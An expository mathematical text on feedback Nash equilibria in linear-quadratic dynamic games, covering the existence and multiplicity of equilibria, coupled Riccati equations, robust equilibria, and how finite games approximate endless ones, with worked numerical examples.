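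From x(0) = (1, 0), player 1's best response is u_1 = −u_2 − 0.5, and player 2's is u_2 = −u_1 − 1. Player 1 therefore wants u_1 + u_2 to equal −0.5, while player 2 wants it to equal −1, so both conditions cannot hold at once. If the players take turns responding, u_1 rises by 0.5 and u_2 falls by 0.5 in every round, without end.

Changing the weight on effort slightly restores a unique equilibrium, but it may be very bad. The table gives the equilibrium from x(0) = (1, 0) when both players have the same weight on effort. If neither player exerted any effort, player 1's cost would be 1 and player 2's would be 5.

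| Price of effort | Push of player 1 | Push of player 2 | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.43 | 0.57 | 1.86 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | −5.38 | 4.62 | 70.9 | 55.7 |
| 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 1.01 | 49.6 | −50.4 | 7,537 | 7,714 |
| 1.1 | 4.63 | −5.37 | 78.4 | 98.3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.88 | 5.28 |

The problem remains when the game has earlier steps, because a feedback equilibrium must still be an equilibrium from every state at the last step, where the players face exactly this game.

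### What "unique" means in the literature

Chen, Molloy and Shames (2025) warn in *Two-Player Dynamic Potential LQ Games with Sequentially Revealed Costs* that even strictly convex costs guarantee neither the existence nor the uniqueness of an equilibrium. Authors often write that finite LQ games have a unique equilibrium. Salizzoni and colleagues say so without qualification in their abstract, but in the paper they assume that the stacked equation has a unique solution at each step. Hambly and colleagues make the same kind of assumption and write of "mild conditions".

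*Optimal Modified Feedback Strategies in LQ Games under Control Imperfections* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2025) lists three conditions that together are sufficient for two players. The costs must have the usual signs, the players must jointly be able to steer the state anywhere, and a matrix with the same determinant as I + S_1 P_1 + S_2 P_2 must be invertible at every step. The game above meets the first two conditions but not the third.

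For continuous time, the abstract of *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games* uses the more careful phrase "generically unique", which also suits discrete time. Φ is singular only when its determinant is exactly zero, which would be a coincidence if the costs came from measurements. The exception still matters in practice because, as the table shows, the equilibrium close to it is unique but has very large gains, and small errors in the data can reverse their signs.

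One would like to know in advance, from the game's data alone, that the recursion will succeed. Salizzoni and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody knew any conditions on A, the B_i and the cost matrices that guarantee it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, have since supplied some. For the model used here, they require

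‖A‖ + 5κ (‖B_1‖ + … + ‖B_N‖) < 1, with κ = √(q R) / r

The norm ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, q and R are the largest norms among the Q_i and the R_i, and r is the smallest eigenvalue of any R_i. The final weights must have norm at most 2q/(1 − ‖A‖²). As long as every P_i is within this bound, the terms added to the R_i in Φ are too small to make Φ singular, and the update keeps every P_i within the bound.

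The condition is strict. The system must be stable on its own, and the players can influence it only weakly. For example, if all the Q_i and R_i are identity matrices and ‖A‖ = 0.5, the norms of the B_i must add up to less than 0.1. Huang and colleagues call their conditions conservative, and the two-agent example with a = 1 violates them even though its recursion never fails. For most games, the practical test is still to run the recursion and check Φ at each step.

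### Noise, targets and discounting

Random shocks raise the players' costs but leave the gains unchanged. If w has covariance matrix W, each shock adds trace(W P_i) to player i's expected cost, whatever the players do. Hambly and colleagues keep track of it with a second recursion,

N_i(t) = N_i(t+1) + trace(W P_i(t+1)), with N_i(T) = 0

and player i's expected cost is x(0)ᵀ P_i(0) x(0) + N_i(0). In the two-step example, shocks of variance σ² add 20/9 σ² to each player's cost. Noise can remove extra equilibria that rest on threats, as Başar showed, but it cannot create the equilibrium missing from the game above.

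Players may also want the state at some target other than zero. Let player i pay (x − l_i)ᵀ Q_i (x − l_i), with its own target l_i. Its remaining cost then has a linear part as well, xᵀ P_i x + 2 s_iᵀ x plus a constant, and its rule gains a constant term, u_i = −K_i x − k_i. The matrices K_i and P_i are the same as before. The constants k_i solve another system with the same block matrix,

Φ k = the stacked vectors B_iᵀ s_i(t+1)

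and the update for the linear part is

s_i(t) = −Q_i l_i + K_iᵀ R_i k_i + A_clᵀ (s_i(t+1) − P_i(t+1) (B_1 k_1 + … + B_N k_N))

One example is a one-step game whose state x is a single number. Player 1 wants x(1) = 1, player 2 wants x(1) = −1, and all weights equal 1. The equilibrium rules are u_1 = −x/3 + 1 and u_2 = −x/3 − 1. If the state starts at zero, the players choose u_1 = 1 and u_2 = −1. These actions cancel, so the state stays at zero and each player has a cost of 2, whereas each would have a cost of 1 if both did nothing.

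Huang and colleagues also show how to avoid the extra equations by adding a component to the state that always equals 1, so that targets become ordinary quadratic costs on the larger state. Their model lets players track outputs, C x + D u, which may depend directly on the controls. This adds terms to Φ but does not change the method.

With discounting, γ_i P_i(t+1) replaces P_i(t+1) in Φ, in g and in the update. If all players share one discount factor γ, multiplying A and every B_i by √γ has the same effect. This rescaling doesn't work when their discount factors differ, but the recursion still does. In a one-step game where both players want to bring a single number to zero and all weights are 1, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 lead to gains of 0.375 and 0.208, so the more patient player makes the larger correction. Patience has less predictable effects in larger games. In a four-player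 example, Huang and colleagues found that one player's cost fell as its opponents became more patient, but rose again when they were almost perfectly patient.

All of this requires the players to know every future cost matrix before they calculate their first control. Chen and colleagues drop that assumption for a class of two-player games whose equilibrium also solves a one-player control problem. Their example is households that schedule their electricity use but can predict the cost of renewable power only a short time ahead, from weather forecasts. At each step, the players assume that the last cost matrices they can foresee will apply for the rest of the game, then compute the resulting equilibrium and follow it. Chen and colleagues bound the difference between the players' average cost and that of the equilibrium calculated in hindsight by a constant that does not grow with the length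 of the game. Part of the bound shrinks exponentially as the players see further ahead, and the rest depends on how much the two players' cost matrices differ.

### Guarding against misjudged opponents

An equilibrium rule is a best response only if the other players do what the calculation assumes. Rabbani and colleagues study a case in which player 2 tries to follow its equilibrium rule but its actuator responds with a lag. If player 1 can measure the error this causes, it can treat the error as an extra state and solve an LQR problem. The solution is the best rule that is linear in the state and the error. The result is not an equilibrium, because player 2 does not change its rule in response to player 1's new one.

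Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, build the caution into the equilibrium itself. Each player imagines an adversary who controls the other players' inputs and tries to raise the player's cost, but who pays a penalty for departing from their actual rules. Write u_−i for the controls that the others' rules prescribe and d_i for those that the adversary chooses instead. Player i then evaluates its own rule by

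J_i = the maximum over d_i of [player i's usual cost with d_i in place of u_−i, minus the sum over time of (d_i − u_−i)ᵀ M_i (d_i − u_−i)]

A *strategically robust dynamic equilibrium* is a set of rules in which no player i can lower this J_i by changing only its own rule. The positive definite matrix M_i sets how cautious player i is. In the limit as M_i grows without bound, the adversary has to copy the other players' rules, and the equilibrium becomes the Nash equilibrium. If M_i is too small, the adversary can drive the cost to infinity.

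The calculation again runs backwards, with twice as many unknowns. Let u_i = −K_i x and d_i = −L_i x, and let B_−i and K_−i collect the other players' input matrices and gains. The conditions at each step are

(R_i + B_iᵀ P_i B_i) K_i + B_iᵀ P_i B_−i L_i = B_iᵀ P_i A

(M_i − B_−iᵀ P_i B_−i) L_i − B_−iᵀ P_i B_i K_i − M_i K_−i = −B_−iᵀ P_i A

and the new P_i is player i's cost against its adversary, including the penalty. Velasevic and colleagues prove that if the two matrices in brackets are positive definite for every player and the stacked system is invertible at every step, there is exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium of this kind, and its rules are linear in the current state. They also give a sufficient condition for invertibility that one can check player by player. It can hold for two players, but when three or more share the same M_i = λI it requires a further penalty on the size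 of d_i, which their model allows. They met no singular matrices in their experiments.

In the motivating example, the state follows x(t+1) = 1.05 x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t), and each player's cost depends only on their effort and the final state. At the Nash equilibrium, each step multiplies the state by about 0.98 for most of the game. Both gains are only 0.033, so if player 2 stopped acting, the state would grow by 1.7 percent per step. If player 1 is cautious, with M_1 = 1.2, and player 2 is not, the factor falls to 0.464, which leaves a wide margin for error. But player 1 then provides nearly all the control for most of the game, with a gain of 0.586, while player 2's gain is close to zero. Over a long game that starts from x = 1, player 1's cost is about 0.44 instead of 0.034 if player 2 behaves as expected.

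Caution also gives an equilibrium to the two-component game that had none. If both players use M_i = m, the theorem applies for every m above 5. With m = 10 and x(0) = (1, 0), the pushes are −1.34 and 0.49, and the players' actual costs are 2.45 and 0.40. As m rises, the players become less cautious and the pushes grow without limit, reaching −84 and 83 at m = 1,000.

Velasevic and colleagues tested the approach on a three-step game in which two players bring a single number from 1 towards 0. They added a random constant to player 2's control and compared player 1's costs over 100,000 trials. Caution lowered the 95th percentile of the cost from 10.80 to 8.12 and the median from 1.35 to 1.26, but it raised the 5th percentile from 0.04 to 0.32. Even without the disturbance, the players' total cost fell slightly when they were cautious. Each player pushed harder in case the other did too little,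 which helps in a game where both push too little at the Nash equilibrium. In the motivating example, however, player 1's caution raises the total cost from 0.07 to 0.44.

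## Does an endless game have an equilibrium, and how many?

An endless game has no last step from which to work backwards, so one has to look for gains that stay the same when worked back one step. If the state is a single number that every player wants near zero, such gains always exist, but a game with N players can have up to 2^N − 1 equilibria. If the state has several components, there may be no equilibrium, one, several or infinitely many.

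These results concern linear rules, u_i = −K_i x, with the same K_i at every step. The counts leave out any equilibria whose rules are nonlinear, change over time or use memory.

### The coupled algebraic Riccati equations

If the rules never change, the cost-to-go matrices do not change either. Dropping the time index from the backward recursion gives two equations for every player i:

P_i = Q_i + K_iᵀ R_i K_i + A_clᵀ P_i A_cl

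R_i K_i = B_iᵀ P_i A_cl

The second equation is the player's optimality condition from before, in a shorter form. Together they are the coupled *algebraic* Riccati equations. The P_i and the K_i are all unknown at once, unlike in the finite game, so the equations are no longer linear. Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam (2024) point out in *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games* that the equations are cubic in the unknowns, while those for continuous time are quadratic.

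A solution is an equilibrium if each K_i is a best response, and the conditions for this come from one-player LQR theory. With the others' gains fixed, player i controls a system with matrix F_i, which is A minus the sum of the others' B_j K_j. The pair (F_i, B_i) must be *stabilisable*, meaning that player i can make the state die out with its own control. The pair (F_i, Q_i) must be *detectable*, meaning that any part of the state that does not die out by itself shows up in player i's cost. The one-player Riccati equation then has exactly one positive semidefinite solution, which gives the best response. If both conditions hold for every player, a set of gains is an equilibrium exactly when it solves the coupled equations with positive semidefinite P_i.

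One cannot check these conditions from the data of the game alone, because F_i depends on the other players' gains. But if every Q_i is positive definite, the conditions hold at any solution with positive semidefinite P_i. The costs at such a solution are finite, so the state must converge to zero, which means that player i can stabilise the system by using K_i.

A stabilising solution of the coupled equations may not be an equilibrium if the players' costs ignore the state. Let x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t), and let each player's cost be the sum of u_i² over time. The coupled equations have a stabilising solution in which both gains are 0.634 and each player's cost from x(0) = 1 is 0.866. Yet either player could reduce its cost to zero by setting its input to zero. The state would then grow by 37 percent per step, but the deviating player's cost doesn't depend on the state. The solution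 is an equilibrium only if players are barred from deviations that destabilise the system. Nortmann and colleagues impose this restriction, and so do Huang and colleagues, whose players discount future costs. The restriction makes no difference when there is no discounting and each Q_i is positive definite, because destabilising the system then gives the deviating player an infinite cost from some initial states.

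In continuous time the equations are

0 = Q_i + K_iᵀ R_i K_i + A_clᵀ P_i + P_i A_cl, with K_i = R_i⁻¹ B_iᵀ P_i

*Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) extends them to noise that grows with the state and the controls. This noise adds a term C_clᵀ P_i C_cl, where C_cl describes how strongly the noise depends on the state under the players' rules. Positive definite solutions again give equilibria, and every equilibrium in linear rules gives a stabilising solution. Unlike noise of a fixed size, it generally changes the equilibrium gains, because the players can reduce it by acting differently.

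### Two players and a single number

*Nash equilibria in scalar discrete-time linear quadratic games* (Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies the smallest case in detail. The state is a single number that moves as x(t+1) = a x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t), and player i's penalty at each step is q_i x² + r_i u_i², with q_i and r_i positive. One can always make the coefficients of the controls 1 by rescaling the controls and the r_i. One can also assume that a is positive, because reversing its sign only reverses the signs of the gains.

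If player j uses the gain k_j, it leaves player i with a system that multiplies the state by f = a − k_j. Solving the one-player Riccati equation gives player i's best response:

k_i = f × (r_i f² − r_i + q_i + √s) / (r_i f² + r_i + q_i + √s)

where s = (r_i f² − r_i + q_i)² + 4 q_i r_i

The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so each player removes part of what the other leaves, but never so much that the state changes sign. Both gains therefore lie between 0 and a at any equilibrium.

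This is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. If player 1 uses a gain k, player 2 has a best response to it, and player 1 has a best response to that. Let h(k) be this last gain minus k. An equilibrium is a value of k at which h(k) = 0.

- If k = 0, player 2 responds with a gain below a. This leaves player 1 something to correct, so player 1's new gain is positive and h(0) > 0.
- If k = a, player 1 already brings the state to zero in one step, so player 2 does nothing. Player 1's best response to that is a gain below a, so h(a) < 0.

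Because h is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between.

To count the equilibria, Salizzoni and colleagues write each best response as a polynomial equation. For player 1 it is

r_1 f k_1² + (r_1 + q_1 − r_1 f²) k_1 − q_1 f = 0, with f = a − k_2

and player 2's equation has the same form. Two equations of degree three can have up to nine common solutions, but these may be complex or fail to stabilise the system. A Gröbner basis, which extends the elimination of variables from linear equations to polynomial ones, reduces the pair to a single fifth-degree polynomial g(k_2). Every equilibrium gain of player 2 is a root of g. Since g is negative far to the left and positive at 0, it has a negative root. It is negative at a and positive far to the right, so it also has a root above a. Neither can be an equilibrium, which leaves at most three.

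The discriminant of g, a number computed from its coefficients, can narrow down the number of equilibria without the need to solve for the roots. If it is negative, the equilibrium is unique, and if it is zero, there are at most two. A positive discriminant does not determine the number. In numerical examples with q_1 = 0.5 and r_1 = q_2 = 1, Salizzoni and colleagues found a positive discriminant both for small a, where the equilibrium was unique, and for large a, where there were three.

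### When one player does nearly all the work

The two-agent example with all weights equal to 1 had a single equilibrium at a = 1. With a = 5 the state grows fivefold at each step if nobody acts, and the polynomial is

g(k) = 5k⁵ − 61.5k⁴ + 240k³ − 289k² − 5k + 12.5

Its roots are −0.20, 0.22, 2.34, 4.58 and 5.36. Only the three in the range from 0 to 5 are equilibrium gains. The table compares their costs from x(0) = 1 with those of the best joint plan for equal players.

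| Situation | Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 | State multiplied by | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with equal gains | 2.34 | 2.34 | 0.32 | 7.22 | 7.22 |
| Equilibrium, player 1 works | 4.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 22.91 | 1.09 |
| Equilibrium, player 2 works | 0.22 | 4.58 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 22.91 |
| Joint control (no equilibrium) | 2.41 | 2.41 | 0.17 | 7.04 | 7.04 |

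In the second row, player 2 is a free rider. Player 1's gain alone shrinks the state to 42 percent of its size at each step, so player 2 has little reason to act. If player 2 did nothing, its cost would rise only from 1.09 to 1.21, and both figures include an unavoidable cost of 1 from the starting state. Player 1's cost is 21 times player 2's, but player 1 cannot lower it by doing less, because with player 2's rule fixed, the state would grow by a factor of 4.78 per step without player 1.

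The extra equilibria appear because the players' best responses become steeper as a grows. At a = 1, near the equilibrium, if one player raises its gain by 0.1, the other lowers its own by about 0.07, so a small imbalance shrinks as the players respond to each other. At a = 5, near the equilibrium with equal gains, the other player responds to the same increase by lowering its gain by about 0.11, so a small imbalance grows until one player provides almost all of the control.

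In this game with equal players, the polynomial splits into two factors:

g(k) = ½ (a k² − (a² − 1) k + a) (2k³ − 3a k² + (a² − 3) k + a)

The cubic factor gives the equilibrium with equal gains, and the quadratic gives the other two. The quadratic's roots have product 1 and sum a − 1/a, so an unequal equilibrium always multiplies the state by 1/a. These roots are positive and different only if a is greater than 1 + √2, about 2.41. There is one equilibrium up to that point and three beyond it. As a grows further, the free rider's cost approaches 1 while the other player's grows roughly like a².

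The total cost is 24.0 in the unequal equilibria and 14.4 in the equal one, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't take total cost into account. The players also disagree about which equilibrium is best, since each prefers the one where the other does the work. In *On the solution set of scalar algebraic Riccati equations* (1999), Engwerda calls the choice between equilibria a non-trivial problem.

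### More than two players

The division into heavy and light work also explains the count for N players. Write c for the closed-loop factor a_cl and σ_i for q_i / r_i, or b_i² q_i / r_i if player i's control has coefficient b_i. In terms of the rescaled gains b_i k_i, again written k_i, the two Riccati equations for player i combine into

k_i² − 2ξ k_i + σ_i = 0, with ξ = (1/c − c)/2

For a given c, each player therefore has two candidate gains, a heavy one ξ + √(ξ² − σ_i) and a light one ξ − √(ξ² − σ_i), so there are 2^N ways to assign gains to N players. An assignment is an equilibrium if it also satisfies a = c + k_1 + … + k_N. Nortmann and colleagues plot the right-hand side of this equation against ξ, with one curve for each assignment. The equilibria are the points where the curves cross the horizontal line at height a.

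If a is large enough, every curve but one crosses the line exactly once, which gives 2^N − 1 equilibria. The exception is the curve for the assignment in which every player takes the light role, because the players then do too little to stabilise a fast-growing system. In the two-player example with a = 5, both players have the heavy gain in the equal equilibrium, and only one has it in each of the other two. At a = 1, both players have the light gain.

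With three equal players, a = 5 and all weights 1, there are seven equilibria:

| Players with the heavy gain | Number of equilibria | Heavy gain | Light gain | Cost to a heavy player | Cost to a light player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.54 | – | 3.96 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 2.09 | 0.48 | 6.08 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.33 | 0.23 | 20.64 | 1.10 |

Engwerda (1999) had already proved the bound for continuous time in *The Solution Set of the n-Player Scalar Feedback Nash Algebraic Riccati Equations*, which shows that a game with positive q_i and r_i has at least one equilibrium and at most 2^N − 1. He also gave exact conditions for uniqueness, which show that the number of equilibria can fall as a increases. In a three-player example with σ_i equal to 9, 8.7 and 8.65, there is one equilibrium for a below about 5.00, then three up to about 5.07, one again up to about 5.18, and at least three after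 that.

Engwerda also showed that adding players can make a unique equilibrium more likely. The same happens in the discrete-time game with equal players and all weights 1. With two players, the equilibrium is unique up to a = 2.41. With three, it is unique up to about a = 3.22, where the number of equilibria jumps to seven.

For discrete time, Nortmann and colleagues prove the following:

- If at least one σ_i is positive, an equilibrium exists for every a.
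- If no σ_i is negative and |a| < 1, so that the state dies out without any control, the equilibrium is unique.
- If every σ_i is zero and |a| = 1, there is no stabilising equilibrium.

In the last case, the players' costs depend only on effort, but they must exert some effort to make the state decay. Reducing any nonzero gain would lower that player's cost, yet if every player's gain were zero, the state would stay where it is.

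A game can have several equilibria if some σ_i is negative. A negative σ_i means player i benefits when the state is far from zero, as a firm might if the state measured its market. In a three-player example with a = 0.3 and state weights of 0.1, −0.8 and −0.9, Nortmann and colleagues found three equilibria. With weights of 0.1, 0.05 and 0, there was only one. In continuous time, though, a system that is stable enough on its own has a unique equilibrium whatever the signs of the σ_i.

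Cavalagli and colleagues give an explicit threshold for equal players. The number of equilibria reaches 2^N − 1 if

|a| ≥ (N − 1) √σ + √(σ + 1/γ)

where γ is the discount factor. For an even number of players the condition is also necessary. The proof relies on an assumption about the number of roots of certain equations, which their numerical results support but which they could not prove. With two players, σ = 1 and no discounting, the threshold is again 1 + √2. In experiments with seven players, they found between 1 and 127 equilibria. The number was highest when the players had similar costs, and it fell as the costs became more different.

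Discounting can allow an equilibrium in which the state grows. Cavalagli and colleagues show that this cannot happen if every σ_i is greater than (1 − γ)² / (4γ²). This threshold is only 0.014 for γ = 0.81 but rises to 1.36 for γ = 0.3, so the result applies to very impatient players only if they care more about the state than about effort.

### A uniqueness claim that was wrong

For the one-player LQR, stabilisability and detectability guarantee a unique solution. In 1995, Li and Gajic published an iterative method for solving the coupled equations of continuous-time games and claimed that similar conditions guarantee a unique equilibrium in those games. Salizzoni and colleagues recount that Engwerda disproved the claim in papers from 1998 and 2000, which showed that a two-player game whose state is a single number can have either one or three equilibria.

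A counterexample takes only a few lines. Let dx/dt = 2x + u_1 + u_2, and let each player pay the integral of x² + u_i². Either player could stabilise the system alone, and both costs depend directly on the state, so the game is as well behaved as the one-player theory could require. The coupled equations are

k_i² − 2y k_i + 1 = 0, with y = k_1 + k_2 − 2

where y is the rate at which the state decays. If the two gains differ, they are the two roots of the same quadratic, so their sum is 2y. This gives y = 2 and gains of 2 ± √3, or 3.73 and 0.27. If the gains are equal, both are 1.55. All three solutions are stabilising, and each player's cost from x(0) = 1 equals its gain.

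### Several state components

Engwerda's 2005 textbook shows that a game whose state is a vector may have no equilibrium, one, or more than one. Putting several one-number games side by side is an easy way to construct games with many equilibria. Suppose two players both control each of two separate numbers, one with a = 5 and the other with a = 4, and all weights are 1. Each part has three equilibria, and the players can combine any equilibrium of one part with any of the other, so the whole game has at least nine. With n such numbers, there are at least 3ⁿ equilibria.

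If both numbers have a = 5, there are infinitely many. Player 1 can do most of the work on the first number and player 2 most of the work on the second. But the system and the costs are now the same in every direction of the plane, so rotating both gain matrices by the same angle gives another equilibrium. After a rotation by 45 degrees the gains are

K_1 = [[2.40, 2.18], [2.18, 2.40]] and K_2 = [[2.40, −2.18], [−2.18, 2.40]]

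Player 1 then applies most of the control when the two numbers are equal, and player 2 does when they are opposite. Each angle from 0 up to 180 degrees gives different gains, and the costs also depend on the angle. From x(0) = (1, 0), player 1's cost is 22.91 before the rotation and 12.00 after it.

An endless game can also have no equilibrium, even when it is stable without control. The one-step game in the previous section, in which player 1 wanted the sum of the pushes to be one number and player 2 another, can be turned into an example. The state now consists of two pairs of numbers, z and y:

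y_1(t+1) = z_1(t) + u_1(t)

y_2(t+1) = z_2(t) + u_2(t)

z_1(t+1) = z_2(t+1) = 0

At each step, player i's cost is zᵀz + yᵀ W_i y + u_i², where W_1 = [[1, 2], [2, 5]] and W_2 = [[5, 2], [2, 1]] are the final weights of the one-step game. All the cost matrices are positive definite, and if nobody acts, the state is zero after two steps.

Consider first the states with z = 0. There, the coupled equations allow only the rules u_1 = λ(y_1 + y_2) and u_2 = −λ(y_1 + y_2), for some number λ. If λ = 0, nobody acts. Otherwise the pushes cancel in the sum, and each player's cost-to-go increases by 3λ²(y_1 + y_2)². When z is not zero, the players' optimality conditions become

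m (u_1 + u_2) = −(m − 1) z_1 − m z_2

m (u_1 + u_2) = −m z_1 − (m − 1) z_2

with m = 2 + 3λ². Both can hold only if z_1 = z_2, whatever the value of λ. Since a feedback equilibrium must work from every state, this game has none in linear, time-invariant rules. With a single number as the state, stability without control was enough for a unique equilibrium, but here it does not even guarantee that one exists.

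Both problems can also arise in games with many interchangeable players. *Limiting Behavior of LQ Deterministic Infinite Horizon Nash Games with Symmetric Players* (2014) splits each player's rule into a gain on its own state and a gain on the other players' states. The gain on its own state is routine to find because it solves an ordinary one-player Riccati equation, but the gain on the other players' states solves a more general equation, which may have no stabilising solution or more than one.

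### Conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

For vector states, there are sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist, but they are restrictive. In 1979, Papavassilopoulos, Medanic and Cruz used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to derive such conditions for two-player games in continuous time. The theorem states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged. Their main condition requires the system to be stable enough on its own, relative to the size of the cost matrices.

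A similar argument works in discrete time. Suppose that ‖A‖ < 1, and restrict the gains so that the products ‖B_i‖ ‖K_i‖ sum to at most some δ with ‖A‖ + δ < 1. Let α be ‖A‖ + δ, q the largest norm among the Q_i, and r the smallest eigenvalue of any R_i.

1. Whatever the other players do within these limits, ‖F_i‖ is at most α.
2. If player i did nothing, its cost matrix would have norm at most q/(1 − α²). Its best response costs no more than that, so ‖P_i‖ obeys the same bound.
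3. From the formula for the best response, ‖K_i‖ is at most ‖B_i‖ q α / (r (1 − α²)).
4. The best responses therefore stay within the limits if (‖B_1‖² + … + ‖B_N‖²) q α / (r (1 − α²)) ≤ δ.

If some δ satisfies the last inequality, the best responses map the set of allowed gains to itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives an equilibrium. For ‖A‖ = 0.5 and identity cost matrices, the best δ is about 0.22, which allows the squared norms of the B_i to sum to at most 0.147. With two equal players, each B_i can have norm up to 0.27. The two-agent example with a = 0.5 has a unique equilibrium even though both of its coefficients are 1, far outside this range.

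Huang and colleagues use a contraction argument. Under the condition they gave for the finite game, each backward step brings any two sets of cost matrices within the bound given there closer together. It multiplies the distance between them by at most ‖A‖ + (1 − ‖A‖)/10, which is 0.55 for ‖A‖ = 0.5. Exactly one solution therefore lies within that bound, and it is a stabilising equilibrium. But for identity cost matrices and ‖A‖ = 0.5, the condition limits the sum of the norms of the B_i to 0.1, while the Brouwer argument allows up to 0.54 for two equal players.

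Even this condition does not rule out other equilibria with larger cost matrices or different constant terms. Huang and colleagues give an example with four players and three state components, where each player has its own target for the system's output. The example satisfies the version of their condition for games with outputs, but it has infinitely many stabilising equilibria in which the players' rules are linear plus a constant.

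## Does a long finite game approximate the endless one?

With one player, the finite problem's first-stage rule converges to the optimal rule of the endless problem as the horizon grows, whatever the penalty on the final state. With several players, the backward recursion may converge to an equilibrium of the endless game, but which one can depend on the final penalties. The recursion may also cycle through several sets of rules, or never settle at all.

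### What a second player changes

P denotes the list of cost matrices P_1, …, P_N, and f denotes one step of the recursion, so that P(t) = f(P(t+1)). The recursion starts from the final weights and runs backward, and a longer game applies f more times. It is therefore a dynamical system whose time variable is the number of steps left to play.

With one player and no final penalty, this system converges. Adding a step can never lower the total cost, so the cost matrix can only grow as the problem gets longer. Its growth is bounded because any stabilising rule has a finite cost even in the endless problem.

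In a game, adding a step can lower a player's cost. Let x(t+1) = 5x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t), and let both players put a weight of 1 on the state, while effort has the price r_1 = 1 for player 1 and r_2 = 2 for player 2. One backward step is then

p_i(t) = 1 + 25 (p_i + p_i²/r_i) / (1 + p_1 + p_2/2)²

where the p's on the right are those of step t+1. Without a final penalty, the equilibrium costs from x(0) = 1 are:

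| Length of the game | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 steps | 9.00 | 7.00 |
| 3 steps | 13.35 | 5.32 |
| 4 steps | 17.55 | 2.68 |
| 6 steps | 23.48 | 1.11 |
| Limit | 24.01 | 1.06 |

Player 2's cost is 7 in a two-step game but little more than 1 in a long one. As the game gets longer, a large state adds more to player 1's cost, so player 1 acts more strongly at the start to reduce it, and player 2 can rely on player 1 to do so.

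### Final penalties select the equilibrium

In their 2025 paper on finite and infinite horizons, Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour prove that if every Q_i is positive definite, the fixed points of f, meaning the lists P with P = f(P), are exactly the stationary equilibria of the endless version of this game. These fixed points are the positive semidefinite solutions of the coupled algebraic Riccati equations, which are equivalent to P = f(P).

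Suitable final weights can therefore produce any stationary equilibrium. If the final weights are the equilibrium's own cost matrices, the recursion returns the same matrices at every step, and the players use the equilibrium rules throughout a game of any length. Choosing these weights requires already knowing the equilibrium.

The game above has three:

| Who does the work | Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Under the recursion |
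|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 4.70 | 0.10 | 24.01 | 1.06 | attracting |
| Both | 2.21 | 2.46 | 6.61 | 14.72 | saddle |
| Player 2 | 0.22 | 4.57 | 1.10 | 44.66 | attracting |

Salizzoni and colleagues tried a million combinations of final weights, and the recursion always converged to one of these equilibria. A recursion that starts anywhere near an attracting fixed point converges to it, while one that starts near a saddle approaches it along some directions and moves away along others. Final weights of 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2 lead to the equilibrium in which player 1 works, but raising player 2's weight to 3 leads to the one in which player 2 works. Near the saddle, an error can grow by 67 percent per backward step, so rounding errors will move the recursion away after about 70 steps even if it starts exactly at the saddle.

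When the players are otherwise identical, a slight difference in their final weights can greatly change the outcome. With a = 5 and r_2 = 1, one backward step multiplies the difference between the two players' costs by 25/(1 + p_1 + p_2). If both final weights are 1, the difference stays at zero and the players share the work equally, at a cost of 7.22 each in a long game. If player 1's final weight is 1.01 instead, the costs for players 1 and 2 are 7.54 and 6.92 in a five-step game, 11.01 and 4.33 in a ten-step game, and 22.64 and 1.11 in a fifteen-step game. At the start of the fifteen-step game, player 1 does nearly all the work.

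For general a, each backward step near the equal equilibrium multiplies the difference by a times a_cl. This factor exceeds 1 exactly when a is greater than 1 + √2, where the two unequal equilibria appear. Below that value, the equal equilibrium attracts the recursion.

### Why one-number games settle in continuous time

Weeren, Schumacher and Engwerda analysed the continuous-time game with two players, whose state is a single number, in *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games*. In continuous time, a pair of differential equations replaces the recursion. The solution of these equations converges to an equilibrium of the endless game for every choice of final penalties, but the limit depends strongly on the penalties. At least one equilibrium is always attracting, and there can be more than one.

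Cartigny and Michel (2002), in *On the Selection of one Feedback Nash Equilibrium in Discounted Linear-Quadratic Games*, give a simpler proof for games without a final penalty. Let dx/dt = a x + u_1 + u_2, with a weight of 1 on the state and a price of effort r_i. If s is the time left to play, the equilibrium gains follow

dk_i/ds = 2a k_i − k_i² − 2k_1 k_2 + 1/r_i, with k_i = 0 at s = 0

A gain can't become negative, because at zero it increases at rate 1/r_i. It also can't exceed a + √(a² + 1/r_i), the gain that player i would use alone. The pair (k_1, k_2) therefore traces a path inside a rectangle. A path in a plane can't cross itself, so it has few possible limits other than a fixed point or a closed loop. Bendixson's criterion rules out loops in a region where the flow shrinks every area, and this flow does so once the gains are large enough. If the effort weights r_1 and r_2 differ,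 the player with the smaller weight always has the larger gain. Only one fixed point has that property, so the path must converge to it.

This argument applies only in continuous time with two unknowns. In discrete time, the recursion jumps from point to point, so it can cross its earlier path. With more players or state components, there are more than two unknowns, and a path can wind around forever without crossing itself.

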